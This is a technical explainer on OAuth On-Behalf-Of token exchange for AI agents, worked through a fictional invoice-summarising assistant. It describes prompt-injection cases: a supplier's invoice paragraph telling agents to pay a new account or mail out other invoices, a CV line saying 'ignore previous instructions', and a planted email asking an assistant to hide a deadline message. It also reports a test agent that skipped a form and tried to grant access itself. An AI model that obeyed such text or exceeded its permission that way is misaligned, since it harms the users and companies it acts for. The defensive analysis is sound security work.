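# OAuth On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange and AI Agents: What It Guarantees and What It Leaves Out

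## How OAuth grants access and how AI agents carry out tasks

On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange lets a program that already has a person's permission to use one service get a separate permission to call another service for that person. It is part of OAuth, the framework behind the web screens where users choose whether to let an application read their calendar or photos. Developers of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose their next action, have also adopted OAuth, because an agent working for someone needs access to that person's mail, files and accounts.

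In a fictional example, Mara, who works at a small manufacturer, asks an AI assistant to summarise last quarter's unpaid supplier invoices and email the summary to her finance director. The assistant needs access to both the accounting system that holds the invoices and the mail system that sends the email.

She could give it her passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than it needs, and she cannot limit that access to some of the data or to a fixed period. She can cut the application off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. Anyone who breaks into the application gets the password and everything it protects.

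OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that represents a limited permission and that the issuer can set to expire. Hardt's text is still the current standard. Its intended successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft in October 2026. It combines the security fixes made since 2012 into one document and drops features that proved insecure.

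### The four parties and the grant

Both versions define the same four roles. Mara is the resource owner (or, more plainly, the grantor), the person who can grant access. The assistant is the client, the application that asks for access. The accounting and mail systems are resource servers. Each holds protected data that other programs request through an API, and decides whether to serve each request. The company's login service is the authorization server, which authenticates Mara and issues the tokens.

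In the usual sequence, the authorization code flow, these parties deal with one another as follows:

1. The assistant sends Mara's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier and the access it wants.
2. The authorization server checks that the person at the browser is Mara and establishes whether she grants the request.
3. If she does, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
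4. The assistant hands the code to the authorization server, proving its own identity if it has credentials, and receives an access token.
5. The assistant presents the access token to the accounting system with each request. The accounting system validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

Mara's password never reaches the assistant. Her decision comes at step 2, before the assistant has fetched a single invoice.

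Step 2 does not have to include a question to Mara. Hardt allows the authorization server to establish approval "via other means", and Hardt and colleagues mention servers that skip the consent prompt if the user has authorised the same client before. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, favours central company policies over a separate approval for every tool an agent might use. One reason is that people who face too many prompts stop reading them. Under such a policy, a setting that an administrator chose months earlier may take the place of Mara's consent.

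### What a token carries

A token's scope is a list of names, each of which adds a kind of access. OAuth doesn't prescribe these names, so each authorization server defines its own. In Mara's company, the accounting system offers `invoices.read` and `payments.write`, and the mail system offers `mail.read` and `mail.send`. The authorization server may grant less than the client requested, provided it tells the client. Under the draft by Hardt and colleagues, server policy determines whether a grant covers only what the user has just approved or also includes scopes she approved earlier for the same client.

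A token also has an audience, which is the only service that should accept it. A token for the accounting system won't work on the mail system, so Mara's assistant needs at least two tokens.

Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one does limited harm. Hardt's sample response gives a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, or one hour. When a token expires, the client does not have to go back to the user if the authorization server also issued a refresh token. The client sends this refresh token only to the authorization server, to obtain new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a refresh token whose life the server extends as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, the client can keep its access for years, although the server can revoke it at any time, for instance when the user withdraws the application's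 permission.

By default, an access token is a bearer token, which means anyone who holds it can use it. Extensions can tie a token to a secret key, so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it. The draft recommends these extensions but does not require them.

OAuth leaves the format of the token open. Many servers use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of named values, or claims, under a digital signature. The standard layout for access tokens comes from Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*. One of Mara's tokens might look like this:

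| Claim | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | issuer: the authorization server | the company's login service |
| `sub` | subject: the party on whose behalf the client acts | Mara's account |
| `client_id` | the client that requested the token | the assistant |
| `aud` | audience | the accounting system |
| `scope` | the access granted | `invoices.read` |
| `iat` | time of issue | 09:00 |
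| `exp` | time of expiry | 10:00 |
| `jti` | identifier of this particular token | a random string |

Bertocci requires all of these claims except `scope`, which should be included whenever the client requested a scope. An On-Behalf-Of exchange can also add an `act` claim, which identifies the party using the token.

When the token arrives, the accounting system runs a fixed set of checks. The token must be marked as an access token. Its issuer must match the expected authorization server, and its audience must include the accounting system. The signature must verify against the authorization server's published key, which rules out any alteration since 09:00. The current time must be before 10:00, with a few minutes' allowance for differences between clocks. The system then compares the scope with the request. The scope `invoices.read` covers a request for last quarter's invoices but not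 a payment.

None of this requires a call to the authorization server, which Hardt and colleagues count as one of OAuth's advantages. In older designs, each resource server evaluated the access policy on every call. In OAuth, the authorization server evaluates it when creating the token, and the resource server only has to validate the token. If the token was created at 09:00, a call at 09:40 relies on the 09:00 decision. Bertocci says the resource server should consider the token's claims together with any other contextual information it has, but the standard does not specify how.

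### How an agent chooses its steps

Under OAuth, an AI agent is a client like any other. Hardt defines a client without assuming anything about how it works internally, so South starts from the position that an agent calling an outside service is acting as a client application. Agents differ from earlier clients in what they do between receiving a token and using it.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, carries out a task. The agent program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the language model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the program do something, such as run a command and report the output. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model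 again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The result of each call is added to the same text as the user's request, and the model chooses the next step based on all of that text. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change the tools it offers during a conversation.

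Larger tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop on its own prompt and reports back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail one such design, which the company runs as a product. The lead agent analyses the question, writes a plan and creates sub-agents to search in parallel. It then reads their findings and decides whether to stop, revise the plan or create more sub-agents.

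A sub-agent works from the orchestrator's description of its task, which may not accurately reflect what the user asked for. In early versions of the system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In other runs, the system created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. The engineers got better results once each sub-agent received an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task. They did not prescribe the steps in advance, because the steps needed in open-ended research can't be predicted, and the agents took different steps even when given identical prompts.

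How far this holds depends on the task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the orchestrator design for most uses, especially where the sequence of steps is known in advance. Its example is an automated code review, in which an orchestrator sends out the same few checks each time and merges the reports. An authorization server could specify much of such a task beforehand, but only the list of checks is fixed, and each sub-agent still chooses its own calls as it reads the code.

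Suppose Mara's company had instead bought a conventional reporting tool that requests the unpaid invoices on the first of each month, adds them up and mails the total to an address in its settings. The developer could list every call the tool will ever make before Mara sees a consent screen. South adds that users instruct conventional software through buttons, forms and menus, which leave a clear record of what the user meant, whereas an agent has to work out the task from a sentence, a scanned document or a forwarded email thread.

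OAuth never verified that the reporting tool would use its access as intended. If the tool had held a token with `payments.write`, a bug or a dishonest developer could have made it move money. The tool's code kept it to its job, and somebody could inspect that code, which did not change with the contents of an invoice.

### Mara's invoices

An agent's behaviour can change in this way through prompt injection, in which the agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. This can happen because a language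 model predicts what comes next from one stretch of text, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and the candidate's data. Training and careful marking of the data make an attack harder, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out. He prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy, a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it.

Ordinary business systems contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and that the inbox may also contain hostile instructions. The same is true of an accounting system that stores suppliers' invoices.

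Mara's assistant is an orchestrator with two sub-agents. It asks an invoice agent to collect last quarter's unpaid invoices, and it will ask a mail agent to send the summary. As Mara worded it, the task requires `invoices.read` and `mail.send`. The tokens may also carry `payments.write` or `mail.read`, depending on what the assistant requested when someone connected it to the two systems and what the authorization server granted.

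One supplier's invoice includes a paragraph that the supplier has addressed to AI agents. It might ask them to pay the bill immediately into a new bank account, or to mail copies of the other suppliers' invoices to an outside address. The invoice agent reads the paragraph along with the amounts and due dates, and may include it in its report. If it does, the orchestrator's prompt will contain requests from both Mara and the supplier.

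The model may well ignore the supplier. If it does not, the mail agent will present an unexpired token with the right issuer, Mara as its subject, the mail system as its audience and the scope `mail.send`. The mail system will accept that token for the supplier's message just as it does for the summary to the finance director. The validity of the tokens in this task therefore does not show whether Mara wanted each action.

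## What an On-Behalf-Of exchange does and what it guarantees

Mara's invoice agent might be part of the assistant's program or a separate service that another team runs. A separate service needs its own access to the accounting system. When the assistant calls the invoice agent, it sends an access token with Mara as the subject and the invoice agent as the audience, so the invoice agent can't use that token at the accounting system. In an OBO exchange, the invoice agent sends the token to the authorization server and gets back a different one that still has Mara as the subject and that the accounting system will accept.

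### The shortcuts that OBO replaces

Developers can avoid the exchange by giving the invoice agent a shared service account. The agent logs in to the accounting system as itself, through OAuth's client credentials flow, in which a program obtains a token without a user. According to *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange*, documentation from the login company Auth0, the downstream service can then identify only the calling application, even if a user started the request. The accounting system therefore can't apply Mara's limits. The account needs enough access for every employee the agent serves, so an employee who isn't allowed to open a certain supplier's invoices could get them by asking the agent.

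Another shortcut is for the invoice agent to forward the user token it received from the assistant, which keeps Mara's name on the request. This works only if the accounting system skips the audience check, or if the authorization server put both services in the token's audience. In either case, any service that receives the token can reuse it at the others. The accounting system also can't detect the invoice agent, because the token names only Mara and the assistant.

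Microsoft, whose Entra ID is a login service for companies, warns developers to send such tokens only to their intended audience. In its example, a client sends an API a token for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data. The API should reject that token and can't exchange it for another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prohibits servers from forwarding the tokens they receive from clients. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines an MCP server as an OAuth resource server and the agent's program as its client. The client must use a `resource` parameter to identify the server it wants to call, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it requests the token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter. The MCP server must check that the authorization server issued each token specifically for it, and must not "accept or transit any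 other tokens".

An MCP server often has to call another API to do its job. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that call, issued by that API's authorization server. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, described this version of the rules, dated 28 July 2026, as current in September. It added that the `resource` parameter and the audience check were not new, but that many people still omitted them.

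Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that exchanges text directly with a program on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment instead. The specification doesn't prescribe how an MCP server obtains the separate token for the further API. South noted in 2025 that this step often relied on custom code. Auth0 lists obtaining this token as a common use of OBO exchange.

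### The exchange, field by field

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines the general form of the exchange. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues wrote it, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it. The program that requests the exchange acts as the OAuth client, even if it normally receives requests as a resource server. The invoice agent takes both roles, receiving a call from the assistant and then making its own call to the accounting system.

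| Field | Status in RFC 8693 | Value in Mara's task |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | required | a fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | required | the token that the assistant sent, with Mara as the subject |
| `subject_token_type` | required | access token |
| `actor_token` | optional | a token that identifies the invoice agent |
| `actor_token_type` | required with an actor token, forbidden without one | JWT |
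| `audience` | optional | `accounting`, a name for the accounting system |
| `resource` | optional | the accounting system's web address |
| `scope` | optional | `invoices.read` |
| `requested_token_type` | optional | access token |

The `audience` and `resource` fields both identify the service where the agent wants to use the new token. `audience` holds a name that the client and the authorization server must both understand. A client that knows only the service's address can put that in `resource`. The authorization server uses either field to choose the policy for that service. If the request lists several services, the client is asking for every requested scope at each of them.

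The invoice agent normally also has to prove its identity, for instance with a secret or a signed token. Jones and colleagues allow an authorization server to accept requests without this proof, but they point out that anyone who stole a token could then exchange it for others.

The authorization server must validate the subject token, and the actor token if the request includes one. It then applies its own policy to decide whether this agent may have this access for Mara. If either token is invalid or the policy forbids the exchange, the server returns an error. Otherwise it returns the new token, usually with its lifetime.

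For Mara's task, the decoded token might look like this, with times in place of the numeric timestamps that real tokens use:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "accounting",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "iat": "09:05",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "jti": "a random string",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The token the assistant sent had the same issuer and subject as the new token. Its audience was the invoice agent, its `client_id` was the assistant, and its scope was `invoices.read payments.write`. It had no `act` claim. The new token can't authorise a payment because the invoice agent asked only for `invoices.read` and the server granted only that.

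After the exchange, the invoice agent holds both the old token and the new one. The exchange does not affect the old token's validity unless that type of token has a special rule, such as a limit to one use. The server chooses when the new token expires.

### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish between impersonation and delegation. If the invoice agent impersonates Mara, then within some defined context it has all her rights and the accounting system can't distinguish it from her. If Mara delegates to the invoice agent, the agent keeps its own identity, and the accounting system can tell that the agent is acting for her.

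The authorization server can limit an impersonation token to a single scope, a few minutes or one use. A delegation token with the same limits permits the same calls, but it also identifies the agent that holds the delegated authority.

The `act` claim records that one party is acting for another. It identifies the actor, sometimes with further details about who the actor is. An expiry time or an audience has no meaning inside `act`, so the claim can't limit what the actor does. If the token results from several exchanges, the claim can also contain earlier actors, one nested inside another.

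Another claim, `may_act`, belongs in the token that the agent presents for exchange and identifies a party that may act for the subject. In the RFC's delegation example, `may_act` in a user's token identifies an administrator. The request includes the administrator's own token as the `actor_token`, and the authorization server issues a token with the user in `sub` and the administrator in `act`.

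Mara's original token could name the invoice agent in a `may_act` claim, and the authorization server could then refuse an exchange by any other agent. But `may_act`, like `act`, contains only an identity, so it can't restrict the invoice agent to reading invoices. The authorization server would also have to name the agent when it issued Mara's token, which is hard if the orchestrator chooses its sub-agents during the task.

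The RFC is less clear about where the identity in `act` has to come from. An example in its appendix includes the remark that "delegation is impossible with only a subject_token and no actor_token". Auth0's exchange request has no `actor_token`, but the resulting token still has an `act` claim because Auth0 requires the requesting service to authenticate and records it as the actor.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, and Auth0's practice is a reasonable reading of the standard. In the appendix example, the client sends no credentials of its own, so the authorization server has no actor to record. The remark is also only a parenthetical in that example, and the rules for the `act` claim do not mention an actor token.

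The same kind of request can produce different tokens, depending on the authorization server. In the RFC's main worked example, a service authenticates with a secret and sends the user's token without an actor token. The token it receives identifies the user but not the service, which makes it an impersonation token. At Auth0, an equivalent request would produce a delegation token. The RFC leaves this choice to the authorization server, so a developer has to check the server's policy.

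An actor token is useful when the client and the actor are different parties. Suppose one platform runs both the invoice agent and the mail agent and authenticates under a single client identifier. If the authorization server copies that identifier into `act`, the accounting system and the mail system will receive tokens that name the same actor. With an actor token for each agent, the server can distinguish them. Auth0 also lets a company register an agent and link it to a client, so that the agent's own identifier appears in `act`.

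### How Microsoft and Auth0 implement OBO

Microsoft and Auth0 both use the name On-Behalf-Of, but they expect different requests and issue different tokens.

| | RFC 8693 | Microsoft | Auth0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant type | token exchange | JWT bearer, with `requested_token_use` set to `on_behalf_of` | token exchange |
| Field for the user's token | `subject_token` | `assertion` | `subject_token` |
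| Audience of the user's token | no rule | the service that makes the request | the service that makes the request |
| Proof of the agent's identity | client authentication, an actor token, both or neither | client authentication | client authentication |
| Claim that names the agent | `act`, if the server includes it | `azp` or `appid` | `act` |
| Source of the permissions | server policy | the user's delegated permissions | the user's role and the client's grant |

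In this flow, Microsoft allows only delegated permissions, which let an application use a signed-in user's access. The application's own roles don't carry over into the exchange, because a user could otherwise reach data through the application that they have no right to see. The flow also works only for users, so a program that obtained its first token without a user must use the client credentials flow for the next service too.

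The middle service cannot show the user a consent screen, so Microsoft requires approval in advance. The application that Mara signs in to can show one screen that covers both itself and the middle service. Alternatively, the destination can preauthorise certain applications, or an administrator can consent for the whole company. If the destination has an extra login requirement, such as a second authentication factor, the exchange fails. The middle service should then pass the error back to the application so that Mara can complete the extra step.

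Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an exchange for AI agents that adds a second token. A company creates agent identities from a parent registration, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. The agent presents the user's token, whose audience must be the blueprint, and a second token that links the agent to that blueprint. Entra ID checks both tokens and the link between them. The second token serves much the same purpose as the RFC's actor token but goes in a different field.

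Users can't interactively consent to these individual agents. An administrator has to approve the permissions on the blueprint, and the agents inherit them. In Mara's company, the invoice agent could therefore read invoices for her even if she had never seen its name.

The resulting token keeps the user as its subject. According to Microsoft, it identifies the agent in `azp` or `appid`, the claims normally used for the client application. The `xms_act_fct` claim contains the code 11 if the actor is an agent. The token can also include the blueprint's identifier. Microsoft recommends logging that identifier but not using it for access decisions, because a rule that admitted the blueprint would admit every agent created from it.

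In Auth0, two settings limit the permissions in an exchanged token. An administrator grants the requesting service certain scopes at the destination, and the user's role determines which of those scopes the user may have. Auth0 tells companies to turn off user consent for these services because the companies own them. Mara may therefore see no prompt for the exchange, as with Microsoft's flow.

A resource server that supports both products has to look for the agent in different claims. The difference also affects the agent's developer, because Auth0 doesn't support the JWT bearer grant for clients linked to agents. McGuinness (2026) attributes inconsistent records of actors to the lack of a common profile and proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. Its labels show whether a party is a person, a service or an AI agent. Auth0 has adopted some of these labels, but each resource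 server has to opt in to receive them. The proposal covers only how tokens describe the parties, and leaves each deployment to decide whether a given actor may act for a given subject.

### The case for OBO and a proposal for naming the agent in advance

In his white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South calls a true OBO flow the foundational pattern for giving agents delegated authority. His main argument is that it improves accountability. Companies often log an agent's API call exactly as if the user had made it, so an investigator can't later tell the two apart. A token that names both parties lets the investigator trace the action to the agent and the user.

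The two names in a delegation token also help when the agent makes a call. South recommends a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each call. This component can use the names to treat the agent differently from the user. For example, Mara's company could let her approve payments herself but block any payment request with the invoice agent in `act`. It could not write this rule with an impersonation token.

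South considers existing OAuth methods, including OBO, adequate when an agent works within one organisation while its user waits, but less so when a task crosses organisations or continues after the user has left. An agent that operates a website through a browser, as a person would, bypasses API authorization. For older systems that expect a plain API key, South suggests that a gateway could exchange a detailed agent token for one, but the older system then receives neither the user's name nor the agent's, and only the gateway has a record of them.

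As an example of a true OBO flow, South cites a proposal by Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*. Dissanayaka also contributed to South's paper, so the two works are not independent endorsements of the idea. Senarath and Dissanayaka object that RFC 8693 starts from a user's token without specifying how the client obtained it, and that it has no step in which the user approves a particular agent. Their proposal adds that step to the ordinary authorization code flow:

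1. The assistant sends Mara's browser to the authorization server with a new parameter, `requested_actor`, that names the invoice agent.
2. The authorization server checks that it recognises the agent. It may then show Mara a screen with the names of the assistant and the agent and the scopes they want.
3. If Mara agrees, the server issues an authorization code tied to her, the assistant and the invoice agent.
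4. The assistant returns the code along with an actor token for the invoice agent. The server checks that this is the agent named in the first step.
5. The server issues an access token that must include the agent in `act`.

The fourth step prevents the assistant from obtaining approval for one agent and then substituting another. The proposal is weaker on consent than its purpose suggests, since the authorization server doesn't have to show the consent screen. The screen should list scopes but doesn't have to describe the task. The assistant also receives the token and makes the calls itself, so the agent named in `act` may not be the program that contacts the accounting system.

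The proposal is not a standard. Senarath and Dissanayaka published its latest version, 02, on 25 August 2025, and it expired in February 2026. The IETF lists no publication stream for it, so it was not on a path to becoming an RFC.

### What a valid token guarantees

Suppose the accounting system receives the token in the example above and runs the checks in Bertocci's standard layout for access tokens. If the token passes, that supports the following conclusions, each under certain conditions.

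| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| The company's login service issued the token, and nobody has altered it since. | The accounting system verifies the signature with the right key, and nobody has stolen the key that made it. |
| The token is for the accounting system. | The accounting system checks `aud`. If the claim lists other services too, they can also accept the token. |
| The token has not expired. | The accounting system checks `exp` against an accurate clock. |
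| The token permits reading invoices and nothing else. | The authorization server granted only that scope, and the accounting system enforces it. |
| The token is for use on Mara's behalf. | The authorization server properly validated the subject token. |
| The authorization server recorded the invoice agent as the actor. | The server included `act` and reliably identified the agent first. |

The scope limits what the token permits, but it doesn't determine which invoices Mara may see. If company rules bar her from the legal department's invoices, the accounting system has to look up that restriction under her name. It can do this with an OBO token but not with a shared service account.

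The ceiling also applies to each token separately. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can reject a call because the token lacks a scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the missing one. If the authorization server issues that token, the agent's permissions grow during the task, although each token stays within its own limit.

The subject claim shows only that the authorization server accepted a token with Mara as the subject. She may have signed in an hour earlier and approved a broad set of permissions, or an administrator may have approved them for her. She didn't have to be present for the exchange or know about it.

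The actor claim has a similar weakness because anyone who steals a bearer token can present it, and the accounting system will still find the invoice agent in `act`. Tying the token to a secret key prevents this, but an exchange may remove that protection. Auth0 doesn't check whether the requesting service has verified the key behind the original token. If the service supplies no key of its own, Auth0 issues an ordinary bearer token without an error message, even if the original was tied to a key. The accounting system can protect itself by refusing tokens that aren't tied to a key.

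Some of the guarantees come from other standards or from the company's own settings, and not from RFC 8693. Jones and colleagues exclude the format and security of the tokens from their standard and set no requirements for how the parties come to trust one another. Even the signature comes from elsewhere, in this case from Bertocci's layout. Apart from the form of the messages, the main rules they impose are these:

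- The authorization server must validate the tokens it receives and reject the request if they are invalid or its policy does not allow them.
- A service that receives the new token must base access decisions only on the main claims and the current actor.
- The parties must send the tokens over encrypted connections.

The company that runs the authorization server decides the rest:

- whether a client has to authenticate
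- which agents may act for which users, and whether to use `may_act` to control this
- whether the new token names the agent
- which services and scopes the token covers
- how long it lasts, and whether revoking the original token affects it
- whether the token is tied to a key

RFC 8693 suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse but requires neither. A company can therefore comply with it while letting an unauthenticated program exchange Mara's token for one that names only Mara, works at several services and carries every scope the company has defined.

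## Why a valid token can authorise an action nobody intended

Suppose Mara's company avoids all of those weak settings. Every agent has to authenticate, each token names one agent and one service, and the mail agent's token carries only `mail.send`. The mail system could still accept an email that Mara never wanted sent.

### Four questions about one call

When the mail agent calls the mail system, four separate questions arise. The token helps with three of them.

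| Question | Where the mail system finds the answer |
|---|---|
| Who is calling? | `act` and `client_id`, plus proof of a key if the token is tied to one |
| What does the token permit? | `scope`, `aud` and `exp` |
| Whose access did someone delegate? | `sub` |
| What did that person want done? | nowhere in the token |

Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request, so they want each decision to take account of the task as well as the credential. According to Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a proposal for controlling agents across a whole session, OBO exchange establishes only whether this client may act for this user at this resource, and it does so when the authorization server issues the token. The agent may then commit what Muruaga calls an "intent violation", an action that its permissions allow but that is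 unrelated to the user's task or works against it.

The argument that this can happen under a correctly configured OBO flow has three steps:

1. The mail system decides whether to accept a call by checking the token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry, scope and current actor.
2. None of these states what the call is for. The scope `mail.send` covers any message to any recipient.
3. The agent chooses the recipient and writes the message after the authorization server has issued the token, and it does so partly from text that Mara has never read.

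A call can therefore pass every check even though Mara did not want it. The first two steps apply to any OAuth client. The third applies to an agent but not to the monthly reporting tool, whose developer fixed the recipient and the wording in advance. OAuth extensions can put more detail into a token than a scope name does, which weakens the second step without removing it.

### One email with four different histories

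Harbour Metals, one of the company's suppliers, has sent invoice 1187. At 09:25 the mail agent presents its token to the mail system with this request:

```json
{
  "to": "finance-director",
  "subject": "New bank details for Harbour Metals",
  "body": "Please pay invoice 1187 to the account ending 402."
}
```

Any of the following could have led to it.

| Case | What happened before 09:25 | Did Mara want the email sent at 09:25? |
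|---|---|---|
| Requested | Mara phoned Harbour Metals, confirmed the new account and asked the assistant to tell the finance director. | Yes |
| Injected | Mara asked only for a summary of unpaid invoices. A paragraph in invoice 1187 told AI agents to send this message. | No |
| Mistaken | Mara saw the new details on the invoice and asked for a draft, so that she could phone the supplier first. The orchestrator told the mail agent to send it. | Not yet |
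| Withdrawn | Mara asked for the email at 09:10. At 09:20 she learned that the account was false and told the assistant to stop, but the mail agent already had its instructions. | No longer |

The mail system receives the same token and the same request in all four cases. It can also check the time and its own records, such as whether Mara's account may send mail, but these are the same too. Any rule that uses only these inputs must give the same answer each time, so the system either delivers the three emails Mara didn't want or blocks the one she did.

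Blocking may sometimes be justified despite its drawbacks. A sensible company might hold every message about new bank details, whoever wrote it, until somebody has phoned the supplier. That rule works because the phone call provides information from outside the request.

The facts that distinguish the four cases are all outside the token. Mara's messages are in her conversation with the assistant, the supplier's paragraph is in the invoice agent's prompt, and the instruction to send the draft is in the orchestrator's message to the mail agent. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two records that would capture some of this. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it went. In the injected case, the delegation graph looks normal, since it runs from Mara to the orchestrator to the mail agent, but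 the provenance graph leads back to Harbour Metals. The mistaken email is harder to catch this way because Mara did ask for that text, and the error was in what the orchestrator did with it.

Some unwanted calls are much easier to stop because a fixed rule can block them. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of a workplace assistant that was meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Vuppala recommends that the application refuse that call from the agent, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it. A fixed rule is enough there because the company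 never wants this agent to grant access, whereas it sometimes does want the mail agent to write to the finance director.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The injected email is a modern case of the problem Hardy named in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its users a compiler that kept statistics about its use in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

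Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in the system directory, but some users might legitimately need to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence.

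He concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the licence, but had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose. If the compiler had opened the debugging file under the user's authority, the operating system would have refused access to the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not extend easily to things other than files.

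Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one, and the file's name alone would not give permission to use it.

An OAuth scope is closer to Tymshare's licence, because the token gives the mail agent permission to send, while the recipient arrives separately as text in the request. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the software security company Semgrep, argues that capabilities are the right tool for agents too, and this is true for one kind of attack. If the mail agent held a capability that could send mail only to the finance director, a supplier's invoice asking it to send copies of other suppliers' invoices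 to an outside address would have no effect, because the supplier cannot provide the capability to send mail there.

The same capability would allow the bank-details email, because Harbour Metals only has to influence what the agent writes to a permitted recipient.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves a general result of this kind for a small programming language. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the object that the deputy should use, but not every attack in which the designation is implicit. Restricting programs enough to rule out those implicit attacks would, according to the paper, make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

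Their alternative is provenance tracking, which follows data from its source through the program. The simpler form tracks only values. The full form also tracks influence on the program's control flow, meaning which instructions run, and they prove that this prevents confused deputy attacks without the restrictions. It would be hard to apply to Mara's assistant, because once an invoice is in a model's prompt, everything the model produces afterwards may depend on it. A strict version would block the summary Mara asked for as well as the unrequested email, since the summary has to contain the suppliers' amounts.

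Another part of Hardy's solution works less well for agents. His compiler had two clear purposes, which a programmer had written into separate places in the code, and it lacked only a way to indicate to the operating system which one applied. A language model doesn't keep its purposes separate in this way. If the mail agent follows the paragraph in the invoice, it can also label the email as Mara's request. Asking an agent to state the purpose of each call therefore gives the mail system a claim to check, but that claim comes from the component that may have gone wrong.

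The mistaken and withdrawn emails involve no attacker, so they are not confused deputy attacks. A capability would limit where those messages could go but would not stop them.

### Narrower scopes and the user's consent

The company should grant the agent fewer permissions, since an agent without `payments.write` cannot pay a fraudulent invoice whatever text it reads. Muruaga makes this the central argument of *Bounded Agents* and tests it under the pessimistic assumption that the model has already followed the attacker's instructions. The experiments insert the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Checking each call against a task declared at the start reduced the share of destructive attacks that got through from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the share of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

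The remaining attacks show the limit of the approach, because a harmful call may need the same permission as a useful one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, designed around such cases. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Removing the permission to mark messages as read would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing ordinary mail sorting.

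Even if the company limited the mail agent to one message, to the finance director, about invoice 1187, all four versions of the 09:25 email would still pass. Muruaga acknowledges that the design controls what authority an agent can use, and in what combinations, but does not determine whether a single authorised action is the right one.

Mara's consent does not show that she approved this particular message. If she saw a consent screen at all, she agreed to let the assistant send mail in general. The screen could not have shown her a message that did not yet exist.

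Consent can be much more specific than that. In Vuppala's design, the agent shows the user exactly what it will submit. The user's confirmation covers a single request for viewing access to one dashboard, and a different dashboard or level of access requires a new confirmation. If Mara had to approve the exact text of the bank-details email, she would have a good chance of stopping the injected and mistaken versions. This works only if the agent cannot press the approval button itself and Mara reads what she approves. Some turns involve hundreds of tool calls, so a company can ask for this kind of approval only for the calls that matter most.

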